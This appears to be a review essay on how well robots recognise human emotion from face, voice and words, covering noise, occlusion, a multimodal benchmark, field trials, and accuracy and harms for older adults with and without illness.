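A robot would probably lose more than this. Li trained and tested each classifier on transcripts from the same software, so the classifier could adapt to that software's typical mistakes. The voice features also came from the original, clean recordings, whereas a distant microphone degrades both the voice and the transcript. A large model that tends to follow the words over the face and voice would be especially vulnerable to transcription errors.

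### Other voices and hidden faces

Television noise is harder to filter out than fan noise because it contains speech, often emotional speech. Software that detects voices won't discard an argument in a soap opera, so the robot may attribute the anger to the person watching. To avoid this, the robot has to identify who is speaking.

Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, describe how a European project called SPRING approached this with ARI, a 1.65-metre humanoid robot. ARI compares when a sound reaches two of its microphones. If the microphones are a distance d apart, the delay between them is τ and the speed of sound is c, the angle of the source is

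θ = arcsin(cτ / d)

The software then matches this direction to a person the camera is tracking. The delay is reliable only when one person is speaking. ARI has a network that separates two simultaneous voices, but the researchers still switched by hand between this network and the software for ordinary noise. They assumed that at most two people would speak at once, and the robot did not listen while it talked. An early version replied to every turn it heard, so it interrupted patients who were talking to their companions.

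A robot's camera can also lose track of people or misidentify them. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) reports that a robot receptionist identified people correctly 89.7% of the time. Most errors happened when people moved quickly, the view was blocked, or the light was poor. *Face versus Body Tracking for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that tracking became fragmented near the edge of the wide-angle view from a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Neither study measured emotion recognition, but a robot can't classify the expression on a face it has lost, and if it picks up the wrong face, it may do worse than with no face at all.

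The tracker may still find a masked face, but the mask covers the lip corners, whose upward pull is the clearest sign of a smile, and leaves the brows and eyes visible. It also muffles the voice, so emotion is harder to read from both face and voice.

One alternative is to rely less on the face. In *A Multimodal Emotion Recognition Approach for Socially Assistive Robots*, Tamantini, Zollo and Cordella (2026) combined body movements from a depth camera with physiological measurements and reached 71.3% accuracy on seven emotions, significantly better than with either source alone. However, physiological monitoring usually requires the user to wear a sensor.

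### The MIME benchmark

In a home, a robot probably has a poor view of the face more often than no view at all. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, presented November 2026) tests this kind of partial loss with MIME, a benchmark of 2,000 clips from films, vlogs and other video. The clips are spread fairly evenly over seven emotions, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Some clips are complete, and others lack fine facial detail, the structure of the face, the whole picture, the sound, or both the sound and one of the two kinds of facial information.

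Seven multimodal language models classified the clips without training for the task. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an overall F1 of 46.6%. The table shows weighted F1 for three of the models. The clip counts are inferred from the published accuracies, since only certain totals could produce those percentages.

| Missing information | Clips (approx.) | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
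|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 44.83 | 40.57 | 24.13 |
| Facial detail | 158 | 49.82 | 46.81 | 22.80 |
| Facial structure | 241 | 50.09 | 40.79 | 34.70 |
| Whole picture | 400 | 42.75 | 39.48 | 48.78 |
| Sound | 400 | 51.34 | 40.64 | 31.64 |
| Facial detail and sound | 208 | 37.31 | 30.75 | 21.98 |
| Facial structure and sound | 192 | 47.33 | 44.43 | 42.36 |

When facial detail was already missing, removing the sound lowered Gemini's score by 12.5 points and Qwen's by 16.1. Jia and colleagues conclude that sound compensates for an unreliable face. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the groups apparently contain different clips. The inferred clip counts add up to about 2,000, the size of the whole benchmark, which suggests that each clip appears in only one condition.

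The rest of the table suggests that some groups of clips are harder than others regardless of what is missing from them. On clips without sound, all seven models scored 10 to 20 points higher when the structure of the face was missing than when only the detail was missing, although losing the structure should leave less information. Gemini scored 6.5 points higher on clips with an intact face but no sound than on complete clips. To measure how much each loss lowers scores, researchers would have to degrade the same clips in all seven ways.

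Oddly, three models were much more accurate on clips with no picture than on complete clips. GPT-5 mini rose from 27% to 50%, GPT-5 nano from 24% to 50%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 23% to 44%. Each group had about 400 clips, so chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. Easier clips can't be the whole explanation either, because the other four models were all 1.5 to 9.6 points less accurate without the picture.

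Something about the video apparently hurt the performance of OpenAI's small models in particular, perhaps because they handle a series of frames badly or because the way the researchers supplied the frames didn't suit them. GPT-5 nano recognised 69% of neutral clips but only 12% of happy ones, and its low F1 score for neutral shows that it often labelled other emotions neutral. It would produce this pattern if it defaulted to "neutral" when it couldn't interpret a video. These results are not evidence that a robot would read emotion better with its camera off.

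Three of the seven models are "mini" or "nano" versions, and the strongest models of late 2026 are absent, so 46.6% doesn't show the best that current AI can do. It may be closer to the performance a company could afford on every turn of a conversation.

Jia and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-plus score the models' explanations, including its own. Its explanations scored 6.7 out of 10 for describing the available evidence and 5.3 for inferring the emotion from it, and the other models showed the same gap. Its explanations also got the highest overall mark, 0.01 ahead of Gemini's, but three experts who marked a sample of 173 clips agreed closely with its scoring.

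### Training for missing channels

A fusion system trained only on complete recordings can fail badly when one channel deteriorates. The per-emotion gate of Marín and colleagues, for example, lost more than 50 points when only the sound was degraded. A common remedy is to randomly replace channels' features with zeros during training. If each of three channels is removed this way with a probability of 0.2 in each example, about 51% of the examples stay complete, 38% lose one channel and 10% lose two. The network then has to learn to recognize emotion from the remaining channels instead of relying on any single one.

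*SocioGesture* (2026) shows how well this can work, though for gestures rather than emotions. A model trained on complete views of the body recognised 96.6% of gestures, but only 31.8% when the hands were hidden and 28.3% when the arms were. Training with parts of the body hidden raised these figures to 84.9% and 79.5%, and changed accuracy on complete views by less than a percentage point. The gain may be smaller for obstructions unlike those in the training data. In emotion recognition, training on degraded sound recovered about half of the gate's loss, compared with two-thirds for the iCub network.

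Another approach is to reconstruct the missing channel. A second network, g, learns from complete recordings to predict, for example, the face features from the other two channels:

x̂_face = g(x_voice, x_words)

Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction x̂_face and the real features x_face. When the camera later can't see the user's face, the system passes the prediction to the fusion network in place of the missing features. One recent system that Jia and colleagues cite uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into plausible features.

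Reconstruction has a built-in limit, because the predicted face comes entirely from the voice and the words. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; x̂_face | x_voice, x_words) = 0

which means that once the voice and words are known, the reconstructed face gives no further information about the emotion Y. It can still raise accuracy by giving the fusion network the kind of input it expects. But if the woman whose daughter cancelled a visit says "I'm fine" in a dark room, the system will fill in something like the average face of people who sounded like her. It can't recover the tears that the camera missed.

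Jia and colleagues also criticise the usual way of testing both methods, which is to delete whole channels from standard corpora. A system that passes such a test can handle a camera that is switched off, but a face half in shadow may be harder because the system still receives features and has to detect that they are poor.

### Delay and limited computing

A robot also has to estimate emotion before the conversation moves on, often with little computing power on board. ARI sent its images and sound over Wi-Fi to a separate computer with a 48-gigabyte graphics card, and a remote server with four more cards ran the language model. A home robot without such hardware has to use smaller models or send recordings of its user to a company's servers.

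Developers also reduce computation by estimating emotion less often. *A Multimodal Adaptive Framework for Social Interaction with the MiRo-E Robot* (2026) describes a dog-like robot whose software makes an estimate once every five video frames.

Some delay is deliberate. Faria, Godkin and da Silva Ayrosa (2025), in *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing*, programmed a NAO, a small humanoid robot, to interrupt its activity only after negative expressions had predominated for a minute. Negative expressions that lasted less than five seconds didn't trigger it. The delay keeps the robot from reacting to single misread frames, but it also makes the robot late to respond to real distress. None of these three projects reports how much accuracy it lost by responding quickly, or how much a longer wait would have added.

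### Robots in use

Several teams have tested emotion recognition with physical robots and report high accuracy.

| Robot | Setting | People | Classes | Accuracy | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, face | Ten-minute scripted sessions | 14 children | 7 | 85% | Yes |
| NAO, voice | The same sessions | 14 children | 4 | 83% | Yes |
| Pepper | Hospital staff looking at pictures | 53, including a group using a PC | 3 | 88–97% | No, analysed afterwards |
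| MiRo-E | Story-guessing game | Tested on recordings of 24 actors | 7 | 89% | Ran live, but scored on the recordings |
| ARI | Geriatric day hospital | 63 patients and companions | Positive or negative face; several vocal emotions | None from the hospital | Emotion module not used there |

The NAO trial is the only one with live scores. Accuracy fell from 92% on standard datasets to 85% live for faces, and from 98% to 83% for voices. The children were five to eight years old, and extra cameras in the room helped when the robot lost sight of a face. But the software had little variety of emotion to recognise. Averaged over the five stages of the session, it labelled about 93% of facial expressions and all the speech as happy or neutral. Faria and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for happy and neutral faces. Since the average for faces was 85%, the software must have done worse on at least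 some of the other expressions, which include the ones that would call for a response.

*The Role of Coherent Robot Behavior and Embodiment in Emotion Perception* (Fiorini, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately a classifier could identify, from video of a person's face, whether they were looking at a positive, negative or neutral picture. Staff at an Italian hospital looked at 60 pictures for seven seconds each. One group saw them on the tablet of a motionless Pepper robot, another on a Pepper that gestured and spoke to match the pictures, and a third on a PC. The classifier's accuracy was 88% with the motionless robot, 97% with the moving one and 94% with the PC.

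These scores probably overstate how well Pepper could read a new user. The researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each person, and only gaze features remained after they removed redundant measurements. Their best method labels a video frame by finding the most similar frames in the training data. Each picture produced roughly 100 to 300 frames. If frames from the same seven seconds fell into both the training and test data, the classifier could match a frame to a near-identical one without learning anything about emotion. A support vector machine, which can't match frames this way, reached only 57% to 68%.

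The labels were also doubtful, because they described the pictures rather than how the viewers felt. With the moving Pepper, people rated the negative pictures at a median valence of 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 9, which is about neutral. The classifier scored its 97% in this condition, where "negative" counted as the correct answer for these pictures even though viewers mostly said they didn't feel negative.

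The MiRo-E's 89% comes from tests on RAVDESS, the corpus of actors performing set emotions, so it is little evidence of how accurately the robot read the people who played the guessing game. Some studies run emotion software on a robot's users without checking its accuracy. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), the software labelled one participant "happy" for 98% of a conversation with a robot. The participant may have enjoyed the conversation, or the software may have mistaken talking or a polite smile for happiness.

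SPRING came closest to the setting where companion robots for older people are meant to be used. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the robot ARI talked with patients and their companions at the Broca hospital in Paris, where people with suspected dementia spend the day waiting between appointments. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report 63 participants, although their breakdown by sex adds up to 53. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes and took place in a small side room with two researchers present, so even this test excluded the noise of the waiting room.

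In the first round, some participants were frustrated because the robot misheard them or could discuss only a few topics. The team then adapted the speech recognition and added a large language model. Average acceptability rose from 15.5 to 20.8 out of 30, still below the usual threshold of 25 for a finished product.

The team had also built software to recognise emotion from the face and voice, and both parts had done well on standard datasets. They did not use it with the patients because, they explain, the hospital differed too much from its training recordings, and collecting and labelling new recordings there would have been difficult and expensive.

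## Are older adults read less accurately?

The patients at the Paris hospital probably differed in age from the people in SPRING's training recordings. Researchers generally expect emotion recognition to be less accurate for older people, and ready-made software does make mistakes on older faces that fit this. But in THERADIA, a French project that recorded students and older adults doing the same exercises, models scored higher on the older group. For healthy older people, the main problem seems to be that developers train their software on younger people. Illness can cause a different problem by removing part of the expression itself.

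### What ageing changes

With age, the corners of the mouth tend to drop, and folds and wrinkles stay visible when the face is at rest. In *Remembering past emotions*, Nazareth, Truong and colleagues (2025) warn that lowered mouth corners can be mistaken for a negative expression, and that lines around the eyes can be mistaken for a frown or a smile. For example, if a program scored the downward pull on the lip corners from 0 to 5 and labeled any face above 1 as sad, a woman who scored 1.2 at rest would be labeled sad whenever her face was relaxed. If she smiled slightly and her score fell to 0.9, the program would label her neutral.

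Researchers disagree about what makes older faces hard to read. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly*, a 2025 review by Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, describes work by Fölster and colleagues that points to wrinkles and folds, and work by Grondhuis and colleagues that attributes the difficulty to declining muscle function. The cause matters to engineers because a program can learn to disregard permanent creases but can't recover movements that the muscles no longer make.

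The same review cites Ko and colleagues, who found that older people showed more negative emotions than younger people and used the muscles of the lower face more. They analysed the expressions by computer, so some of the negative emotion they found could be a misreading of older faces. If older people rely more on the lower face, they will also be harder to read while they talk, because speech distorts the mouth more than the brows.

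Palmero and colleagues cite research in which older people's facial and vocal expressions were less intense than younger people's. Weak expressions are harder to recognise at any age. In the virtual coach recordings, computer screen reflections in people's glasses also interfered with estimates of where they were looking, so the researchers noted by hand who wore glasses and whether their eyes were clearly visible.

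The voice changes too. Many older voices sound rougher or breathier, and many older people speak more slowly. A model that doesn't know how someone normally sounds could interpret permanent roughness as strain, or slow speech as low arousal. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, tested it with 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danish adults aged 55 to 82. Each person said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. The podcast-trained voice model from Wagner and colleagues then estimated the valence V and arousal A of each utterance, and the researchers measured how far the estimate fell from a target point for that emotion:

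distance = √((V − V_target)² + (A − A_target)²)

The study found no significant difference between the age groups. But with 12 people in each group, the test would probably have missed anything but a very large difference. The speakers were also acting out emotions, which may have hidden any tendency of older people to express themselves less strongly.

Nazareth and colleagues cite a study by Pennebaker and Stone in which people used more positive and fewer negative emotion words as they aged. Older adults' wording may therefore sound happier while their resting faces look sadder. A system that gives more weight to words would then miss some sadness, and one that gives more weight to the face would report sadness that isn't there.

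### Parkinson's disease, stroke, depression and dementia

Parkinson's disease reduces facial movement, so a person can be amused and barely smile. It also tends to make the voice quieter and flatter. Palmero and colleagues cite a method for detecting early Parkinson's disease from how action units change over time. Many emotion classifiers use the same measurements, so changes large enough for software to detect the disease can presumably alter the emotion estimate too.

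A stroke can make one side of the face droop, pulling down a corner of the mouth whatever the person feels. It can also make it harder to find or pronounce words, so the transcript contains less information about emotion. Some people cry or laugh after a stroke without feeling sad or amused, so a system that correctly recognised the crying would still be wrong to infer sadness.

Dementia often affects vocabulary early and can later take away most speech. Gaya-Morey and colleagues note that people with cognitive decline may come to communicate mainly through emotional expression. A robot would then rely most on face and voice with these users, who are also the least able to tell it when it has misread them.

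Depression differs from the other conditions because a flat voice and a still face can be symptoms of it. A program can detect the flatness correctly and still miss the symptom if its only suitable label is "neutral". Parkinson's disease can produce much the same face and voice in someone who isn't depressed, which makes it harder to use such software to screen for depression.

Accuracy figures for these groups are scarce, partly because researchers screen them out. Palmero and colleagues recruited healthy people with good hearing and sight who lived independently. Nazareth and colleagues excluded anyone with memory problems. THERADIA did include people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia, but the comparison with students combines them with the healthy participants.

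In the THERADIA comparison, *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) also cite a review of emotion recognition in clinics that found small samples, very different protocols and poor reproducibility. They add that researchers often train a model on one population and apply it to another without checking that it still works. A model's accuracy on healthy volunteers is therefore almost no guide to how well it will read a care home resident with Parkinson's disease.

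### Five of 92 face collections

The most commonly cited statistic about older people in training data comes from Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*. They examined the documentation of 92 collections of face images and found that only five explicitly included people over 65 and only one included people over 85. Borre and colleagues repeat the figure in their discussion of speech without mentioning that it describes faces. It doesn't measure how many speech collections include older voices.

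The figure is also uncertain because only 24 of the 92 collections recorded any information about age. The other 68 could contain older people who weren't counted, and collections of celebrity photographs almost certainly do. Even the recorded ages are unreliable, because crowdworkers guessed some of them from the pictures.

Several collections of facial expressions include few or no older people, which is discouraging for anyone building a robot for them. Cohn-Kanade, a long-established collection, stops at age 50, and NimStim at 35. The average age in the Radboud Faces Database is 21. Two of the five collections that go past 65 show expressions in everyday images, but both stop at 70. In the one that reaches 85, a collection of Iranian faces, fewer than 1% of the people are over 80.

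Palmero and colleagues knew of only two specialised collections of unacted emotion in older people besides their own. One was the speech corpus for the elderly emotion task in the 2020 ComParE challenge, a speech analysis competition. It contains personal stories, and entrants could use both the voice and the words. The other, ElderReact, has more than 1,000 video clips of older people reacting spontaneously to things, though Palmero and colleagues suspect that some people exaggerated for the camera. Neither collection includes older people talking to a machine, and people tend to express less emotion to a machine than to another person.

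### Ready-made software on older Spanish speakers

A developer without suitable recordings will probably start with an existing model. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues, 2025) tested existing models on the 78 Spanish participants from the virtual coach recordings. The face models had been trained to recognize eight expressions using AffectNet, a large collection of face images, and were about 63% accurate on that collection.

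The models largely agreed with the human annotators about happy faces, but they often labelled neutral faces as sad and usually labelled pensive faces as sad or neutral. Lowered mouth corners would produce this error, but it may also come from a difference in procedure. Before labelling each person, the annotators watched up to a minute of that person's video to learn what the face looked like at rest, while the models judged each frame without that baseline. López Camuñas and colleagues had no younger comparison group, so the models might make the same mistake with younger adults looking at a webcam.

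Smiles were a poor guide to whether people's words were positive. Annotators labelled the words as positive in 34.0% of the moments when a smile detector found a smile, and in 33.3% when it didn't. The researchers suggest that many of the smiles were polite or showed that the person was listening.

A text model trained on Spanish social media also made mistakes, especially with negative remarks, which it tended to label neutral. Its agreement with the annotators ranged from 25% for one participant to 80% for another, with most between 40% and 70%. The participants shared a nationality, were all over about 65 and talked to the same coach, so age can't explain much of that spread.

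The team also filmed 16 people (average age 77) talking to a human interviewer about food, music and books. The text model found negative remarks more often in these interviews than in the conversations with the coach. The recordings had no human labels yet, so the model's accuracy is unknown. But if people complain less to a machine, a robot will get weaker evidence of unhappiness than a human visitor would.

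### EMPATHIC: older adults and a virtual coach

Palmero and colleagues trained their own classifiers on recordings of older people instead of using existing ones. The recordings, from the EMPATHIC project, cover 153 people with an average age of about 72. Each person had two conversations of five to ten minutes with the on-screen coach, one as an introduction and one about eating habits. A hidden operator controlled the coach, a set-up researchers call a Wizard of Oz study.

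Annotators from each country labelled the sound without the picture, and others labelled the picture without the sound. They found very little strong emotion. Of about 75,700 short labelled stretches of speech, 95% were calm, 152 were sad and 92 were tense. The final video labels contain no sad faces, so the researchers kept only three classes for the voice (calm, pleased and puzzled) and three for the face (neutral, happy and pensive). EMPATHIC therefore can't show whether software recognises sadness in older people, which is probably what a carer would most want to know.

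The table shows unweighted average recall when the classifiers were trained on people from all three countries. Random guessing would score 33%. To predict the voice labels, the classifiers used the voice and face. To predict the video labels, they used the face, gaze and head movements, plus the voice when the person was speaking.

| Country | People | Voice labels | Video labels, speaking | Video labels, silent |
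|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 78 | 67.3% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| France | 44 | 63.4% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Norway | 31 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| All three | 153 | 68.3% | 72.7% | 74.7% |

Norway's lead on the voice labels is an artefact of how the scores were averaged. Only 29 Norwegian test segments were labelled puzzled, and some rounds of testing contained none, so the researchers averaged the scores for those rounds over the remaining classes. The classifier recognised 79% of calm segments, 75% of pleased ones and 31% of puzzled ones, and a plain average of the three is about 62%. The low French score may partly reflect less consistent labelling, since annotators' agreement on the voice labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.55 in France, compared with 0.69 in Norway and 0.79 in Spain.

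Silent faces were easier to read than speaking ones in Spain and France, as one would expect if mouth movements interfere. When the voice was left out of both conditions, a fairer comparison because silent people provide none, Spanish and French participants scored six to seven points higher when silent. Norwegians scored two points lower, but with 31 people that gap could easily be due to chance.

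Adding training data from other countries usually improved emotion recognition from faces. Training classifiers on data from all three countries instead of one raised the score for speaking faces from 62.8% to 68.7% in France and from 68.5% to 74.2% in Norway. The score rose only 1.5 points in Spain, which already had the most recordings. For French voices, the extra data lowered the score slightly, perhaps because vocal expression depends more on language and culture than facial expression does.

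A score of 68% also overstates how well the system would work for a user. The voice-label system recognised about 76% of calm segments, so it labelled about 15,000 of the 62,000 calm test segments pleased or puzzled. Only 2,634 segments really had those labels. Even if the system had caught all of them, about 85% of its "pleased" and "puzzled" answers would have been wrong. A coach that reacted to each of these answers would mostly be reacting to calm people.

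All the participants were older adults, so the study can't show whether younger people would have been easier to read.

### THERADIA: the same exercises at two ages

Fournier and colleagues compared older and younger adults, a comparison missing from EMPATHIC. The original THERADIA corpus contains recordings of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, doing computer exercises for memory, language, attention and planning. A virtual assistant, again controlled by a hidden operator, introduced the exercises and gave feedback. For the new study, 52 French students with an average age of 21 did the same exercises under the same procedure.

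The experimenters provoked feelings in 32 of the students by varying how hard an exercise was, whether the assistant called it easy or hard, and whether the assistant then criticised or congratulated the student. For example, a student might fail a task that the assistant had called easy and then be criticised for it. This produces frustration more reliably than a chat about food does.

Six student annotators rated 1,496 short clips of the young adults for the intensity of 23 emotions. The researchers kept the five that were useful in both age groups: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. The annotators also rated five appraisal dimensions: how unexpected the situation was for the person, how pleasant it was, how well it suited their wishes, how well they could cope, and how alert they were. The last is arousal, which other researchers usually treat separately from appraisal.

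The models made separate predictions from automatic transcripts, the voice and the video, then combined them (late fusion). The researchers trained the models on one age group, the other or both, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. They counted a result as better than chance only if the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was clearly above 0.1. The numbers in brackets are Bayes factors, which show how many times better the results fit the stated conclusion than its opposite. A factor above 10 is strong evidence, and one below 3 is weak.

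| Training data | Tested on | Emotion words | Appraisal, one rating per clip | Appraisal, moment by moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same age group | Students | Above chance (7) | Above chance (over 1,000) | Above chance (over 100) |
| Same age group | Older adults | Above chance (over 100) | Above chance (over 1,000) | Above chance (over 1,000) |
| Other age group | Students | At chance (19) | Above chance (57) | Above chance (23) |
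| Other age group | Older adults | Inconclusive (2) | Above chance (14) | Above chance (14) |
| Both | Students | Inconclusive (2) | Above chance (over 100) | Above chance (over 1,000) |
| Both | Older adults | Above chance (over 100) | Above chance (over 1,000) | Above chance (over 1,000) |

In a study by Fournier and colleagues, models of emotion words trained on older adults performed at chance on students. The result was inconclusive for models trained on students and tested on older adults, which is the case that matters for a companion robot. The paper's conclusion that models of emotion words fell to chance when moved between age groups is therefore accurate in only one direction. The paper also concludes that appraisal models kept working across age groups.

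They explain the advantage of appraisal by arguing that emotion words are social conventions, while appraisals are closer to the processes that produce an expression. The statistics support a more modest reading, that appraisal models stayed above chance on the other age group because they had started higher. When models were trained and tested on students, the average CCC was 0.37 for appraisal ratings of whole clips and 0.25 for emotion words. Moving to the other age group lowered both scores by similar amounts, with very strong evidence against a difference between the two drops.

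Part of that advantage may arise because annotators agreed less on the emotion words than on the appraisals. Their ratings of the five emotion words correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.38, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the appraisal ratings. A model can't predict a rating well if annotators barely agree on it. Appraisals may still be the better choice for a robot, particularly one that sets tasks. In an ordinary conversation, with no exercise to pass or fail, annotators might find it much harder to judge whether someone is coping.

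Training a model on both age groups neither improved accuracy nor clearly reduced it, compared with training only on the age group being tested. A manufacturer could therefore use one model for all ages, as long as its training data includes older people.

### Why older adults scored higher

Models did better on the older adults than on the students with every kind of label and every choice of training data. In questionnaires, the older participants reported that they were more engaged and less tired, liked the assistant more and had less desire to give up. Fournier and colleagues suggest that they may therefore have shown a wider range of emotion. The researchers also suggest that older people express themselves more consistently than students.

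A wider range would raise the scores even if the models' errors were the same size. Suppose that the predictions equal the annotators' ratings plus random errors with a standard deviation of e, and that the ratings have a standard deviation of s. Then

CCC = 2s² / (2s² + e²)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 0.89. If the ratings vary only half as much and the errors stay the same, it falls to 0.67. For this reason alone, a system would get low scores on bored students who looked much the same throughout.

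Fournier and colleagues also suggest that the older adults' richer expressions made training more effective. This can't be the whole explanation, because even models trained only on students did better on older adults. Something about the older adults' recordings or labels made prediction easier.

The emotion labels may be unreliable. Gaya-Morey and colleagues note that an observer's age affects how they read a face, and students annotated the new recordings. If young annotators rely on simple cues when they judge an older person, a model could learn those cues and score well without reading the person's emotions any more accurately. The published comparison can't rule this out.

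The older participants had volunteered for an experiment and enjoyed it. A resident who is tired, in pain or fed up with the robot may show much less emotion, and could be as hard to read as the students were.

### What older people say they feel

Both EMPATHIC and THERADIA used observers' labels, so their scores don't show how well software detects what older people feel. Nazareth and colleagues instead collected self-ratings from 17 Dutch adults aged 66 to 86. They visited the participants at home and discussed happy and sad memories with them, using photographs and documents the participants had chosen. After each memory, the participant rated how they had felt at the time and how they felt now, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

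For sad memories, ratings for the present averaged 0.41 higher than ratings for the past, and many present ratings were near the middle of the scale. For happy memories, the difference was only 0.08. A woman who describes her husband's funeral may therefore use sad words but feel fairly calm. A robot that classified her story would identify the sadness of the event but misread how she feels now.

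The researchers then tested how well automatic measurements of the face, voice and words accounted for the ratings, using R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a model explains.

| Measurements | Feeling at the time (R²) | Feeling now (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Words | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Voice | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Expression was somewhat more closely related to the remembered feeling than to the present one. The face was the most useful single signal, despite wrinkles and glasses. Longer pauses went with more negative feelings, both remembered and present.

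These figures are probably too high for a robot. The statistical models could also use whether the researchers had asked for a happy or a sad memory, a strong clue that a robot wouldn't have. The researchers fitted and tested the models on the same 17 people. They also split 95 memories into 625 segments and analysed each one separately, although participants gave only one pair of ratings per memory. For the present feeling, the paper gives an R² of 0.39 in one place and 0.28 in another.

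Some of the facial results were odd. A raised upper lip, which researchers usually associate with disgust or other negative emotions, accompanied positive feelings. Nazareth and colleagues suspected that talking had caused this, but the results were still unclear when they analysed only the silences.

### Expressions or training data?

If older people's expressions were the main problem, software would read them less accurately even after training on people their age. Some studies report this. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sönmez varied the ages in the training data and found older faces the hardest to recognise. Palmero and colleagues cite two other studies, one of voices and one of faces, in which models trained on older people did worse than models for other age groups.

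THERADIA suggests the opposite, but it doesn't directly contradict the studies of faces, because its comparison between age groups combined words, voice and video. Among the students, words were the most useful channel. Older people's faces could be harder to read even if their words are easier. A robot that relies on its camera could then be less accurate with older adults, even if a robot with a good transcript isn't.

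There is also direct evidence that training data affects accuracy. In another experiment that Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe, training for a specific age group raised accuracy by 22% compared with training that ignored age. Park and colleagues give an encouraging precedent from gender classification. Commercial programs often failed on women with darker skin, but after the developers retrained them on more balanced data, the error rate fell nearly tenfold on a similar test.

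For healthy older adults, most of the deficit probably comes from the training data, and a smaller part from faces that move less. For people with Parkinson's disease or the effects of a stroke, more of it comes from how they express emotion, and training on recordings of healthy people of the same age won't correct that.

"Older" is also too broad a category for choosing training data. Fournier and colleagues cite an experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues on posed expressions, in which leaving age groups out of the training data affected accuracy on people outside the training ages, particularly those in neighbouring groups. Training on more age groups tended to improve accuracy on ages missing from the training data. A dataset that stops at age 70 may therefore prepare a model poorly for an 88-year-old user, even if it is described as including older adults.

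## What happens when a robot misreads an older person?

The harm from misreading an older person depends on how the robot uses the emotion label. The person may soon forget a misjudged reply, but a false alert or a wrong entry in a care record can lead other people to act without the person knowing why.

Tian and Oviatt (2019), in *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction*, divide robots' mistakes into performance errors and social errors. A performance error makes the robot seem less competent at a task, for example when it fails to register a command in a noisy room. A social error breaks a social norm and damages the relationship, for example when the robot interrupts at a bad moment. Misreading an emotion can be both, since a technical failure may produce a tactless reply. But Tian and Oviatt define each kind by its effect on the user's opinion of the robot, so neither covers errors the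 user never notices, and both missed distress and a false alert to a relative can go unnoticed.

The table separates five consequences by strength of evidence. "Observed" means someone has recorded the consequence, "inferred" means it follows from known error rates, and "feared" means it is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

| Consequence | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that doesn't fit | Observed, but not in older users | Interviews after a laboratory experiment |
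| Lost trust | Observed in a video survey, but not in older users | Older adults' trust did not fall significantly after a robot's physical mistakes |
| Missed distress | Inferred | Systems fail to detect some negative emotions |
| False alarms to family or staff | Inferred | Distress is rare and systems often mislabel calm people |
| A wrong entry in a care record | Feared | Social workers have observed similar errors from AI transcription tools |

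### Reactions to a reply that doesn't fit

Software can misread older people's faces during conversations with robots. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, 35 people aged 70 and over talked to a person and to Navel, a 72-centimetre humanoid robot. In eight of the 33 recorded robot conversations, software labelled the person's face as sad or disgusted at least a quarter of the time. The researchers reviewed the videos and found that these labels often appeared while people were trying to understand a question or think of an answer. They concluded that the software had probably mistaken concentration for negative emotion.

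These misreadings did no harm, because a hidden operator chose Navel's replies from a script and the researchers analysed the faces separately. A robot that acted on the labels might have consoled someone who only needed time to think.

*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) describes a video survey of 133 people in which some of the robot's replies were wrong on purpose. The situation was either positive or negative, and the robot's response was accurate, neutral or inaccurate. Each participant saw one of the six combinations. Trust fell when the response didn't match the user's feelings. In the negative situation, however, participants rated the robot as more empathic when it responded as if things were positive.

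The two results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps people took a cheerful response to bad news as encouragement, even though it made the robot seem less reliable. They might also be more forgiving of a robot in a video than of one that misreads them. The woman whose daughter cancelled a visit might not find it empathic to hear "How lovely, a free Sunday!" Whatever the explanation, a robot can earn a high empathy rating while getting the emotion wrong, so such ratings are poor evidence of accuracy.

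Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, studied misreading during practical work. They began with 36 videos of people making a wooden bird feeder while a robot fetched and removed materials. Sixty online workers described the people's emotions in their own words. Two automated systems also produced descriptions. One combined a face classifier with software that names objects, and gave answers such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". The other, Google's Gemini 2.5, wrote a sentence or two. A program then scored how positive the wording of each description was, from −1 to +1.

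On average, the first system's answers scored 0.43 lower than the observers' descriptions. Hong and colleagues conclude that the face classifier often gave negative readings where observers saw neutral or positive states. That fits what happened with the older people talking to Navel, but the lower score alone doesn't prove it, because an answer of "neutral" would probably score about zero, which is also lower than the score for an observer's "content and focused".

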